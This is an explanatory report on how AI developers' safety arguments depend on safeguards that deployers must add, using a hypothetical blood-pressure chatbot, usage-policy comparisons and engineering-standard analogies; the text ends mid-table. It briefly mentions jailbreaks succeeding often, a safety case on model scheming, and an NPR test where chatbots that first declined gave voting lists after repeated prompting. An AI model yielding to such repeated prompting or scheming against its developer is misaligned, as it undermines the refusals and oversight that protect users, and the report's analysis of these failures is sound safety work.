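# Safety arguments that rely on safeguards deployers must add

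## Who builds, who deploys, and what a safety argument claims

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large AI models and sell access to them to deployers, the businesses that build products on top of the models. Some writers call the deployer an integrator or operator, and EU law often calls it the "provider" of an AI system. Developers' usage policies, the published rules on what customers may do with a model, require some deployers to add protective measures, such as having a professional check the model's output. A developer may then count those measures when it argues that its model is safe enough to sell, although it does not carry them out and usually does not check them.

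These required safeguards come in four main kinds. Human review means a qualified person checks an output, and can change it, before anyone relies on it. AI disclosure means telling people that they are talking to an AI, or that an AI contributed to advice or a decision about them. Content moderation screens user inputs and model outputs, and blocks dangerous or prohibited material. A domain restriction limits a product to certain subjects, tasks or users.

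A hypothetical clinic runs a chatbot for patients with high blood pressure. Patients report their readings and side effects, and the chatbot suggests changes to their medication. The developer requires the clinic to have a clinician review every suggestion before the patient sees it. The clinic also puts a notice above the chat window, filters messages for signs of self-harm, and restricts the chatbot to blood-pressure drugs. *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) lists clinical conversational assistants among the safety-critical systems that now use general-purpose AI.

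### One request, four parties

A patient writes that she gets dizzy when she stands up. The clinic's software adds her list of medicines, her recent readings and a system prompt (standing instructions that she does not see). It sends all of this to a cloud reseller, a company that rents out computing power and access to other firms' models. The reseller runs its copy of the model and returns a draft reply that tells her to halve her evening dose. The clinic's software puts the draft in a queue, where a clinician compares it with the patient's record and approves, alters or rejects it. The patient, who is the end user, reads a reply only after this review.

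| Party | What it sees of this request | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Often nothing, when the clinic buys through a reseller | The model's training, its built-in refusals, the usage policy |
| Cloud reseller | The prompt and the draft, for models whose traffic it keeps | Abuse detection, and whether the clinic has access at all |
| Deployer (the clinic) | The prompt, the record, the draft and the clinician's decision | The system prompt, the data supplied, the filters, the queue and its staffing |
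| End user (the patient) | Her own message and the final reply | What she types, and whether she follows the advice |

A clinician reviews the draft after it has left the model. If the clinic removed the review queue and sent drafts straight to patients, the traffic through the reseller would look the same. The system prompt might state that a clinician will check everything, but that would not show that the review still takes place.

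How much of the prompt and draft the developer can read depends on how the clinic bought access. On Bedrock, the service through which Amazon's cloud business sells models, AWS copies each developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the developer has no access to logs, prompts or outputs. According to AWS's *Data retention*, customers who use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 must also let AWS keep prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and review them. AWS no longer passes this data to Anthropic. In June 2026, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* described a setting, then compulsory for Claude Fable 5, that sent the data to Anthropic for possible human review.

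The reseller has some power over the clinic. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the reseller can ask customers how they use the service, and can suspend those who break the terms or don't answer. But its detectors look for abuse, so they are unlikely to flag a polite exchange about dizziness.

Developers can see a little more of how their models are used when customers buy from them directly. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes 30-day storage for its most capable models. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations, and people review them only through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags something. OpenAI also logs API traffic for up to 30 days by default. It lets approved customers keep their content out of those logs and makes them responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies.

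Both companies have been working on ways to see less of their customers' data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a scheme in which monitoring data can stay in the customer's own cloud account and warnings go to the customer, with no human review by Anthropic required. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system in which OpenAI learns the category and severity of a problem but sees none of the content unless the customer chooses to share it. A clinic has good reason to want this, since the content is its patients' medical history, but it leaves the developer knowing even less about how the clinic uses the model.

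Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, treat this as normal in AI supply chains, where each party sees and controls only the components it manages and typically nobody sees them all. They describe a workplace mental-health chatbot. An employee types that he feels overwhelmed, a database adds his messages about deadlines and late nights, a separate AI service classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model writes a therapeutic reply. A moment of stress ends in a formal report, even if no single component failed. The clinic could have the same problem if its self-harm filter held back a message from a patient who took a double dose by mistake. The clinician would then never see a message that badly needed an answer.

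### Claims, evidence and assumptions

A safety argument is a reasoned claim, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers call a full written version a safety case, and they have long prepared safety cases for regulators in aviation, healthcare and other industries. Many draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which was developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *GSN Community Standard* (2021) defines an argument as a connected series of claims intended to establish an overall claim. Each claim may rest on further claims, but the lowest-level claims should rest on evidence, such as a test result, an analysis or a record.

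*LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on using language models to review such diagrams, defines an assumption, by contrast, as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement accepted as true".

 The claim that rests on an assumption holds only if the assumption is true. For the clinic's chatbot, a developer's argument might run as follows:

- Overall claim: the model is acceptably safe for suggesting changes to blood-pressure medication in outpatient clinics.
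- First supporting claim: the model seldom suggests a harmful change. Evidence: its results on a set of test cases that doctors have marked.
- Second supporting claim: the harmful suggestions it does make do not reach patients. Assumption: the deployer will have a clinician review this.

Suppose the tests show one harmful suggestion in 200, and the clinic's chatbot makes 4,000 suggestions a year. It would then make about 20 harmful suggestions a year, but the developer has no evidence about what happens after the chatbot makes them, because the tests only measure how often they arise.

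The usage policy proves that the developer asked for a review, and a signed contract would prove that the clinic agreed to one, but neither would show that the clinic staffs the review queue. To support the assumption with evidence, the developer would need something like the clinic's review records and a study of how many wrong doses clinicians catch.

A safety argument can legitimately rest on assumptions. In the GSN standard's own example, the argument that engineers have eliminated every hazard assumes that they have identified every credible one. Writing an assumption down lets readers dispute it, though the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that the notation does not make an argument true. Unwritten assumptions do more damage. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that its models were unable to scheme,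 meaning to pursue hidden aims against their developer's wishes. The reviewers could not tell whether "the model" meant the language model alone or also the tools, memory and guardrails around it. They also could not find out in detail which teams would use it, for what, and under what oversight. That case covered use inside the company, where developer and deployer are the same firm. These details are much harder to supply when there are thousands of outside deployers.

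### Upstream and downstream safety

The clinic's chatbot involves two traditions of safety work, which McDermid, Jia and Habli call upstream and downstream (*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, 2025). Upstream work assesses the model mostly apart from any particular use, for example whether it can help someone make a bioweapon, whether it can evade human control, and how easily users can talk it out of its refusals. Downstream work assesses a system in the setting where people use it. Their example is the same humanoid robot in two places. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In a factory the people at risk are mainly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

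For the clinic, upstream tests might show that the model answers pharmacology questions accurately. Downstream questions would include whether the patient record lists drugs that another hospital prescribed, and how many drafts a clinician has to clear in an hour. The same error rate can be tolerable or disastrous depending on the answers. McDermid and colleagues point out that traditional engineers may aim for at most one unsafe failure in a million operations, while in evaluations of AI models, jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) have succeeded tens of percent of the time. They do not conclude that such models are unacceptable, because acceptability depends on the context of use, which the upstream frameworks largely leave out.

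Downstream engineers also try to design systems so that no single failure can cause harm. If the clinician reviews each dose, a harmful one reaches the patient only when the model errs and the clinician misses it, but without that review the model's error is enough. A developer that wrongly assumes the review therefore misdescribes the system's design, which is a worse mistake than a slightly wrong number.

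A developer could try to analyse its model once, for every use. Carmakers do something similar with a "safety element out of context", a part that engineers analyse without knowing which vehicle it will go into. McDermid and colleagues report from experience that this is difficult even for an electric motor, because the analysis has to cover every arrangement a manufacturer might choose, such as a motor for each wheel or drive to the rear axle only. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor.

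Their alternative is a safety case in linked modules. One module covers the general-purpose model and draws on tests and red teaming, in which experts try to make the model misbehave. Another covers the wider system, including its human oversight. The clinician's review belongs in the system module, because the clinic knows the facts about it. At present, the two modules are seldom combined. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worked through a fictional robotics company's decision about using an AI coding agent. They found that such customers would benefit from a safety case for the model as a component, but that frontier developers do not currently make these available. So the clinic has no developer's module to build on, and the developer makes assumptions about the clinic's part.

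*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects to separate safety cases for separate stages of a model's development, arguing that a safety case is valuable because it evaluates the whole. The objection also has some force when the work is divided between developer and deployer. With the clinic's self-harm filter, for example, a reviewer could approve the model and the filter separately and miss what they do together. That is a reason for someone to examine how the parts interact, but modules are still needed because no one party has all the facts.

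### The problem from each side

The clinic is often the only party that can add the safeguard, because it employs the clinician, holds the patient's record and controls what appears on the clinician's screen. The developer can train the model to recommend seeing a doctor, but it cannot provide a clinician to do the review. Leaving the review to the deployer is therefore sensible, and a developer that ignored deployers' safeguards altogether would overstate the risk at clinics that review properly.

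The developer and the clinic can each become less careful, though, because they expect the other to be careful. The developer can easily assume that the safeguard will be in place, but checking it takes much more work. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that developers choose the risk categories, set the thresholds and then judge their own mitigations sufficient. When a deployer is responsible for the mitigation, the developer is judging work it may never observe. At the clinic, review takes up clinicians' time, and a manager who reads that the developer has shown the model to be safe may decide that a quick glance is enough.

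A developer who counts the clinician's review in a safety argument has to answer three questions. The first is whether the review works, meaning that a clinician with a full queue would catch most of those 20 harmful suggestions. The second is whether it is in place, both in this clinic and in the others that use the model the same way. The third is how the developer would know if it were missing. The credit, meaning the reduction in risk attributed to the review, depends on the first two answers, because even an effective review doesn't reduce risk at a clinic that doesn't do it.

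## Listing the safeguards a developer leaves to deployers

A developer can't judge whether a clinician's review works until it knows exactly what review its rules require, of which outputs and by whom. These rules are usually spread across a usage policy, the support articles it links to, the service terms and the customer's contract, and a reseller may add more. Whoever makes the list should record the date of each document, because developers often rewrite them. Anthropic's current usage policy took effect on 12 November 2026 and OpenAI's on 20 November, and each replaced a version just over a year old.

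Developers write some safeguards as plain instructions and others as bans with an exception. OpenAI, for example, bans tools that give people tailored advice requiring a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". A deployer whose tool gives such advice must therefore involve a licensed professional. Searching a policy for "must", "without" and "unless" finds both kinds of safeguard. Each entry needs to state what triggers the safeguard, who has to act, what is excluded and any proof the developer wants.

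### Anthropic's requirements

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets extra requirements for recommendations about individuals in eleven high-risk areas: legal, medical, finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, healthcare access, public benefits and services, and legal status and adjudication. The medical area includes adjusting a dose and interpreting someone's symptoms to advise on side effects, so it covers the clinic's chatbot. Employment includes ranking job applicants and changing a worker's shifts.

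A qualified person with the authority to change such a recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before anyone delivers it as advice or acts on it. To qualify, the reviewer must have the training or experience to evaluate the output, and a licence if the law requires one for the underlying activity. The reviewer remains responsible for what the clinic delivers or decides. The deployer must also tell the person who gets the advice, or whom the decision is about, that AI helped produce it.

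A separate rule applies whatever the subject. Every consumer-facing chatbot or agent that communicates directly with outside users must disclose that it is an AI, at least at the start of each session or in the product's interface. The clinic therefore has to tell the patient both that she is talking to an AI and that AI produced the dose advice. A notice above the chat window can cover the first, but she may well assume that the clinician who approved the reply also wrote it. A bank that uses the model to refuse loans by letter has no chatbot to label, but it still has to tell the applicant that AI was involved.

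Separate requirements apply to equipment that acts on the model's outputs without human approval and can move through shared space, apply force that could injure someone, control hazardous energy or materials, act on the human body, control safety systems, or run industrial processes. A qualified individual must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. The equipment, or a controller that does not depend on the model's output, must enforce limits on speed, force, dose and the like. For example, if a clinic connected the model to an infusion pump, the pump or a separate controller would have to block an excessive dose regardless of the model's output.

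The exclusions matter as much as the requirements, because a safety argument can't count a review that the developer doesn't require. Anthropic doesn't require review of general information, wellness content, or explanations of advice that a qualified person has already given. Some messages in a conversation may need review while others don't. The clinic's chatbot may explain without review why the doctor prescribed an evening dose, but if the patient then mentions her dizziness and the chatbot suggests halving the dose, a clinician must check that suggestion. Someone must either build software that can tell the two messages apart or send both to the clinician.

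Anthropic also excludes internal drafting, summaries and analysis that are not the final recommendation. Suppose the clinic used the model only to summarise patients' records, and a clinician chose the doses. The summary could leave out a kidney problem and lead the clinician to the wrong dose, causing the same harm as before, but Anthropic would not require anyone to check the summary against the record.

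A further exception covers decisions wholly favourable to the individual. Where the law permits, a deployer may skip human review before paying an insurance claim, approving cover for care that a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a healthcare service, or granting or continuing a public benefit. Partial approvals and reduced amounts don't qualify. Approvals outside those four situations don't either, so a bank still needs a reviewer before it grants a loan. The exception removes only the review requirement, and Anthropic warns that other legal obligations, such as disclosure, may still apply. An insurer could report that people review "all high-risk claims decisions" and mean only refusals and reductions, so a developer that assumed every claim was reviewed would overstate the safeguard.

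It is also hard to tell who must act. Anthropic uses "users" for everyone who submits inputs, including businesses, customers of cloud resellers and the end users of their products. It places the high-risk requirements on anyone who uses the model to make a high-risk recommendation. If a software company builds the blood-pressure chatbot and sells it to fifty clinics, the company and the clinics could each think the other is supplying the clinician. The list should name one party for each safeguard, even where the policy doesn't.

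### What changed between 2023 and 2026

The first version of these duties, in Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), was shorter. It required businesses giving consumers legal, medical or financial advice to have a qualified professional review the content, and to disclose their use of Anthropic's services. It also banned automated decisions about credit, jobs and housing. Those subjects are now among the eleven areas where AI may make the recommendation if a qualified person reviews it. The two rules are similar, since a decision that someone properly reviews is not fully automated. But if the reviewer approves everything, the decision is effectively automated, as in the uses Anthropic banned, so more now depends on how well deployers do the review.

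Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) made the high-risk requirements a separate category. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) limited them to outputs that consumers see, excluding dealings between businesses. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents, quotes the resulting phrase, "specific consumer-facing use cases", in its *Provision record* (2026). The November 2026 text omits that phrase.

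Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of the latest changes as clarifications, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, a German article for product teams, reports that the company says the duties are unchanged. For some deployers, though, the duties probably did change. In 2025, a firm that sells CV-ranking software to employers could have argued that it was exempt because its output went to another business. The policy now lists candidate ranking by name, with no exception for sales to businesses. If such a firm had no reviewer in October 2026, it may have read the old rule correctly, and a developer comparing compliance before and after the change should not count it as having ignored its duties.

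Anthropic has dropped other safeguards. Until November 2026, automatically generated content for outside publication counted as high-risk and required human review and AI disclosure. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, found that this category was removed when the list changed from seven broad categories to eleven areas. A 2025 safety argument that counted on editors reviewing automated news articles therefore relies on a safeguard Anthropic no longer requires. Rijo also found that Anthropic can now act when it suspects a violation, whereas the old text had it act once it learned of one. This makes action easier, but it is unlikely to help much when a clinician is missing, because the absence doesn't show up in the traffic and so raises no suspicion.

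### OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) leave two main safeguards to deployers. Anyone who builds or offers a tool that gives others tailored advice requiring a licence must appropriately involve a licensed professional. Nobody may automate high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review. These actions include decisions, transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect someone's rights, safety or access to essential services. OpenAI gives twelve examples of sensitive areas, including medicine, employment, insurance, critical infrastructure and migration.

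Both are looser than Anthropic's versions. A doctor who approves every dose is involved, but one who helped write the system prompt might also claim to be. OpenAI doesn't define "appropriate", and its human-review rule sets no qualifications for the reviewer. If the clinic's chatbot ran on an OpenAI model, the developer could argue that a dose suggestion is a step affecting the patient's safety and therefore needs human review. That reading is reasonable but requires an extra inference, whereas Anthropic's policy states the requirement explicitly.

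The wording has also changed over the past year. ConductAtlas describes OpenAI's October 2025 version as restricting the automation of high-stakes "decisions", while the new version restricts "actions", including decisions. The change matters for AI agents, which can submit a form or move money without anyone calling it a decision. The licensed-advice rule, as Practice Source quoted it in 2025, covered giving such advice, but it now applies to those who build or offer tools for others. OpenAI bans deceit and impersonation, but its usage policies have no general rule that a chatbot must identify itself as AI, so a developer can't cite them to count AI disclosure as a safeguard across all its deployers.

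Microsoft sells access to models through its cloud, and its rules start with duties for every application. Version 2.0 of its Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct, from April 2025, requires customers to put strong technical controls on inputs and outputs, disclose AI-generated output, test continuously, maintain appropriate human oversight and give users a way to report problems. Customers may not let an application make decisions without appropriate oversight if those decisions could seriously affect someone's finances, job, legal position or rights, or cause physical or psychological harm. People must be able to monitor systems that act with little or no human intervention, notice anomalies and step in.

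The word "appropriate" also leaves much to the customer's judgment here. A customer could decide in good faith that checking a sample of outputs once a month is appropriate for a chatbot that suggests doses. Microsoft's code is still broader than the other two because it requires something like content moderation everywhere. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's usage policy includes a general duty to filter inputs and outputs. OpenAI offers deployers moderation tools, and Anthropic refers those whose products serve minors to further guidelines in a support article. So the clinic's filter for signs of self-harm and its restriction to blood-pressure drugs are probably its own choices. They may be excellent safeguards, but a developer can't cite a rule to justify assuming that other clinics have them.

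A deployer that buys access to a model through a reseller must follow the reseller's rules as well as the developer's. Anthropic's policy covers customers of cloud providers, and Cornelißen points out that this includes anyone using Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud.

| Safeguard | Trigger | Who must act | Proof required in the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: review by a qualified person | A recommendation about an individual in one of the eleven areas, unless an exclusion applies | Whoever uses the model to make the recommendation | None |
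| Anthropic: disclosure that AI was involved | Advice or a decision that rests on such a recommendation | The same party | None |
| Anthropic: disclosure by chatbots | A consumer-facing chatbot or agent communicates with outside users | Whoever runs the chatbot | None |
| Anthropic: human stop control and independent limits | Hardware acts on outputs without approval and falls in one of the six categories | Whoever connects the model to the equipment | None |
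| OpenAI: involvement of a licensed professional | A tool gives others tailored advice that requires a licence | Whoever builds or offers the tool | None |
| OpenAI: human review | Automation of a high-stakes action in a sensitive area | Whoever automates the action | None |
| Microsoft: input and output controls, testing, AI disclosure | Every application | The cloud customer | None |
| Microsoft: human oversight | Decisions or actions with serious consequences for an individual | The cloud customer | None |
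| Microsoft: monitoring and means to intervene | A system acts with little or no human intervention | The cloud customer | Documentation of its capabilities and limits, with no duty to submit it |

The last column covers only the policies, and a contract can require more. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) leaves existing agreements in force, including any permissions they expressly grant. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) prevail over a customer's agreement where the two conflict. Anthropic may agree to different use restrictions with certain government customers. A developer should read the clinic's contract, or ask the reseller to read it if the reseller holds it, before writing that nobody asked the clinic for review records.

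### Which risk claims depend on deployers

The next step is to compare the list with the claims in the developer's risk reports and system cards, which describe a new model's tests and safeguards. It helps to separate everyday harms, such as a wrong dose or an unfair loan refusal, from catastrophic misuse, such as help with a biological weapon. Anthropic covers the two in different documents. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, while the high-risk requirements in its usage policy protect individuals' health, legal rights, money and access to housing, education and services.

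A developer can reasonably count deployers' safeguards towards claims about everyday harm. Most clinics want to keep their patients safe, and a clinic that skips the review is more likely to be busy than malicious. Catastrophic misuse is different because the deployer may be the attacker, and someone who wants help with a pathogen won't add a safeguard that would stop him. An honest company's filter could still block a malicious end user, but he could switch to a product without one or open his own API account. Even if 95% of deployers had good filters, he would only need to find one deployer that didn't.

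Claims about catastrophic misuse should rest mainly on the developer's own tests and controls. Anthropic bans weapons work and unauthorised hacking, and runs real-time safeguards that may block outputs in some domains. Customers with legitimate work in cybersecurity or the life sciences can apply for adjusted safeguards. A reviewer should be suspicious if a system card supports a claim of low catastrophic risk by citing a deployer's duty to review outputs.

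Some dependencies on deployers are easy to miss because no usage policy lists them. Anthropic's update on its election safeguards earlier in 2026 described simulated conversations that tested whether its models would help with influence operations, which are coordinated attempts to manipulate public opinion. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 90%. Anthropic added that the deployed models run with additional monitoring and "our system prompt", which further reduce the risk.

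The test results describe the models' behaviour, but the further reduction depends partly on a system prompt that Anthropic writes. In a product built on the API, the deployer writes the system prompt. A deployer that wanted the same reduction would have to supply its own election instructions, although the usage policy does not require them. The list should have a row for this kind of protection too.

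### Protections that stay in the developer's own app

A test before the US midterm elections of November 2026 made this a public dispute. Dewey Square Group, working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, put real voters' questions to seven chatbots, as McQue (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. In October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten.

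Anthropic spokesman Michael Aciman replied that the researchers had done part of the work through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit answered that it had compared Claude's API and web responses internally and found them similar.

Either answer is a problem for a safety argument. If Anthropic is right, a voter-information service built on the API has weaker protection than Anthropic's own app, Claude.ai, and results from the app overstate the service's safety. If the nonprofit is right, the app's extra safeguards did little for these questions, and Anthropic shouldn't rely on them much in either the app or the API. Aciman said only that safeguards "may" have been off, and an internal comparison is weak evidence on the other side, so the dispute doesn't settle how large the difference is. A developer could measure it by running the same questions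 through the app and the API and publishing both error rates.

NPR also ran its own test, asking five chatbots whom to vote for in New York races. All five declined at first, but after two or three prompts four of them, including Claude, produced lists of candidates. Aciman said the lists reflected the criteria in NPR's prompts, and that Anthropic had recently updated Claude's default instructions on Claude.ai to improve its answers to such requests. That update doesn't affect deployers that write their own instructions.

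Figures on how often a risk arises may not carry over either. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) draws on an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai concerned elections or voting, and people asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01%. Those rates are reassuring for a general-purpose app, but nearly every conversation on a county's voter-help chatbot would be about voting, so the same error rate would mislead a far larger share of its users.

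Much the same argument took place in 2024 over a model that anyone could download. *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (AI Democracy Projects, 2024) tested five models, including Meta's Llama 2, on 26 questions. None of the five correctly explained that Texas bars voters from wearing campaign hats at the polls. A Meta spokesman told Fortune (2024) that the findings were "meaningless" because they didn't mirror what people typically experience with a chatbot. He added that developers building on the model should read Meta's guide to responsible use, but he wasn't sure whether the guide mentioned elections.

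A deployer that runs downloaded weights on its own computers gets whatever caution the developer trained into the model, but not the developer's monitoring or the instructions and filters in the developer's app. For an open-weight model, the list of safeguards left to the deployer should therefore start with every protection in the developer's own product that is not part of the weights.

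## Writing a required safeguard as a condition that can be checked

Most entries on such a list state a duty but give no way to check whether a particular clinic has carried it out. Makers of parts for cars, factories and railways have a similar problem, because many parts are safe only if the installer takes certain steps. The makers write those steps down as conditions, and the installer has to show that it has met them. The equivalent for an AI model is a condition of use, which states in checkable terms what the deployer must do for the developer's safety claim to hold.

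### Parts for cars and factories

The "safety element out of context" comes from ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles. According to Electronic Specifier's *Components taken out of context*, the idea at first puzzled many component makers and made them critical of the standard, but most have since got used to it.

When a company designs a car part, such as a microcontroller, without a specific vehicle in mind, it imagines a plausible vehicle and writes down its assumptions. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) lists the resulting documents. They include assumptions of use, which are conditions the company expects the finished vehicle to meet, such as time limits and safety mechanisms elsewhere in the car. The company shows that the part is safe under those assumptions, and the part's safety manual explains how the carmaker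 must integrate, configure, test and validate the part.

The carmaker then has to check the assumptions against the real vehicle. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, part of a Microchip chip manual, states that the system integrator must verify and fulfil all of them. The manual's introduction also requires integrators to comply with the diagnostic mechanisms they select. Under ISO 26262, reviewers must also check the carmaker's work, and they must be more independent when the potential harm is greater. Under a usage policy, by comparison, the clinic is expected to fulfil an assumption but not to verify it or show anyone the result. Even carmakers and their suppliers have found it hard to divide the work. *Safety Element out of Context* (2012) lists the distribution of safety work along the supply chain among the challenges of applying ISO 26262.

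IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, requires a safety manual for every part claimed to comply with it. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022) explains why. The manufacturer knows how its part fails but has no direct knowledge of the system around it, the process it protects or the facilities for maintaining it. The integrator knows these things but rarely knows how the part works internally.

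The Association's checklist for a manual has 22 items, including the intended applications, any functions that nobody should use for safety, and how to report failures. Another item covers the checks that outside equipment must perform and how those checks relate to the failure figures in the manual. An AI developer that relies on the clinic's review needs the same kind of entry, stating which of its safety figures assume a review and which don't.

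The manufacturer must justify the manual's claims with evidence, and the integrator must show that its design stays within the manual's limits. Independent assessors can first examine the part, with access to confidential design information, and then the finished system. Many manufacturers also advertise a certificate, but a part with a certificate and no manual doesn't comply with the standard. The 61508 Association warns that certification is "neither sufficient nor necessary", and that the figures on a certificate may describe only the best case.

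The Association also considers failure rates with two or three decimal places misleading, because engineers can predict equipment failure rates only to within a factor of ten or so. A developer that reports one harmful dose suggestion in 200 should likewise give a range and say what patient information its test cases contained.

### Railways

EN 50129, the European standard for electronic signalling, has the most thorough rules for tracking conditions from one company to the next. The text published by the Dutch standards body NEN (2018) requires a supplier of a generic product to turn its assumptions about context, interfaces and hazards into "safety-related application conditions", which cover matters such as configuration, maintenance and operating instructions. If the next company up the chain can't meet a condition, it must list it in its own safety case so that the duty isn't lost.

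Whoever builds the system for a particular line must then give evidence of having met each condition or correctly passed it to the people who will operate and maintain the line. An independent assessor reports on the safety case, and the railway company decides whether to accept the system. Ireland's rail regulator, CRR, treats generic safety cases only as supporting material and requires a safety case for the specific project before it authorises anything. The current edition of the standard, BSI's *BS EN 50129:2026* (2026), keeps separate provisions for generic and specific safety cases.

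The same rule would help the company that sells a blood-pressure chatbot to fifty clinics. The company can't supply a clinician, so it would have to pass the review condition to each clinic in writing, and each clinic would have to show who does the review.

An incident in Wales shows how a condition can fail even with these measures in place. On the evening of 19 October 2017, a signalling computer restarted and failed to load temporary speed limits near seven level crossings. Four trains ran without the limits the next morning, and one passed through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h. Nobody was hurt. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, found that the system needed an independent check of the upload to reach the required level of safety. The supplier, Ansaldo STS, intended signallers to make this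 check by looking at a display. But a single software fault could affect both the upload and the display, so the display showed signallers the limits as loaded.

The design documents never clearly defined how the display would get correct data. Network Rail (the client) and an independent safety assessor both had to review those documents, and neither noticed the gap. A clinic could easily make the same mistake. If one faulty import supplies the list of medicines to both the model and the clinician's screen, a drug missing from the prompt will also be missing from the screen, and the clinician could review every draft carefully and never catch the error. A condition of use therefore has to cover the information shown to the reviewer as well as the review itself.

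RAIB also wanted clients to document what they expect of each supplier and to keep safety evidence traceable. Network Rail has since reported completing the work, according to RAIB's *17 2019 Cambrian Coast line*. Deployers can also set conditions for developers. For example, a clinic could ask the developer for its dosing test results before signing.

### Contracts between modules

Safety engineers can state the same kind of dependence more formally, as an assume-guarantee contract. Each module of a safety case lists what it assumes and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. Goal Structuring Notation has a special symbol for the contract that joins two modules. For the clinic's chatbot, the contracts might be:

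- Developer's module. It assumes that the prompt lists every medicine the patient takes. It guarantees that at most one dose suggestion in 200 is harmful.
- Clinic's module. It assumes that at most one suggestion in 200 is harmful and that the chatbot makes no more than 4,000 a year. It guarantees that on average no more than two harmful suggestions a year reach patients, because clinicians stop at least 90% of them.

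Two of the 20 harmful suggestions a year get through, which is a tenth. The check is to find, for each assumption, a guarantee or piece of evidence that supports it. Suppose the clinic's database lists only the drugs that the clinic prescribed. That doesn't support the assumption that the prompt lists every medicine, so the developer's guarantee no longer applies, and the clinic's guarantee, which depends on it, fails too. Someone who compared the two lists would find this problem before it harmed a patient.

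Modules can also form circular arguments. The developer might skip its dosing tests because clinicians will catch mistakes, while the clinic cuts its review time because the developer says mistakes are rare. Each assumption would then match a guarantee, but no evidence would support either. On a railway project, the independent assessor should look for both kinds of fault. When a clinic buys access to a model online, nobody has that job unless the developer or the clinic assigns it.

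### How a usage-policy clause ranks as a safeguard

ISO 14971, the medical-device standard that ISO (2019) published and confirmed as current in 2025, ranks the ways of reducing a risk. According to BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*, a manufacturer should first try to make the design inherently safe, for example by building electrical equipment so that nobody can touch the live parts. If it can't, it should add protective measures such as covers, barriers or alarms. Information for safety, which includes warnings, instructions and training, comes last.

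The manufacturer must verify that it has put each measure in place and that the measure works. According to BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* (2019), it should also combine measures to get risk as low as possible, so a warning label doesn't make up for a missing cover.

By this ranking, a usage-policy clause is information for safety. It tells the clinic to arrange a review, much as a label tells a nurse to wear gloves. It may well be weaker than the label, because the person who accepts the policy is probably a manager or a software engineer, and the clinician may never read it. Unlike a label, the policy binds the clinic by contract. That gives the clinic a reason to comply and lets the developer cut off access if it learns of a breach, but it won't stop a particular wrong dose.

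The review can rank higher than the clause that requires it. If the clinic's software can't send a dose suggestion until a clinician approves it, the review is a protective measure. A chatbot that only collects readings and symptoms, and leaves every dose to the clinician, would be safer by design, though it would save less of the clinician's time. After the incident in Wales, RAIB recommended a similar change, a technical fix that would remove the need for signallers to verify automatic uploads.

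Before rewriting a clause, a developer should consider whether something stronger could replace some of the instruction. For instance, the developer could offer software companies a ready-made approval queue that blocks unapproved messages. The clinic would still have to staff the queue, so staffing would need a condition.

### Rewriting the review clause

Anthropic's clause requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" each dose suggestion. It is more precise than OpenAI's and Microsoft's equivalents, but it still has four defects as a condition of use.

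The first fault is that "meaningful" is undefined, so a reviewer could count either a two-second glance or a ten-minute check as meaningful. Second, the clause has no clear owner when one company builds the chatbot and another employs the clinicians. The OPC Foundation's *Safety manual*, a template for industrial devices, has the same fault because it leaves one timing setting to "the vendor or the integrator, or both". Third, the clause requires no evidence. Finally, it doesn't specify what happens when the safeguard fails. It implies that a draft must wait if no clinician is on duty, but it doesn't specify how long the draft may wait or what the patient sees in the meantime.

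A version for the clinic's chatbot could look like this, with illustrative figures:

| Part of the condition | What the clinic or its software company must do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The clinic supplies the reviewers, and the software company supplies the queue | A signed schedule that names both |
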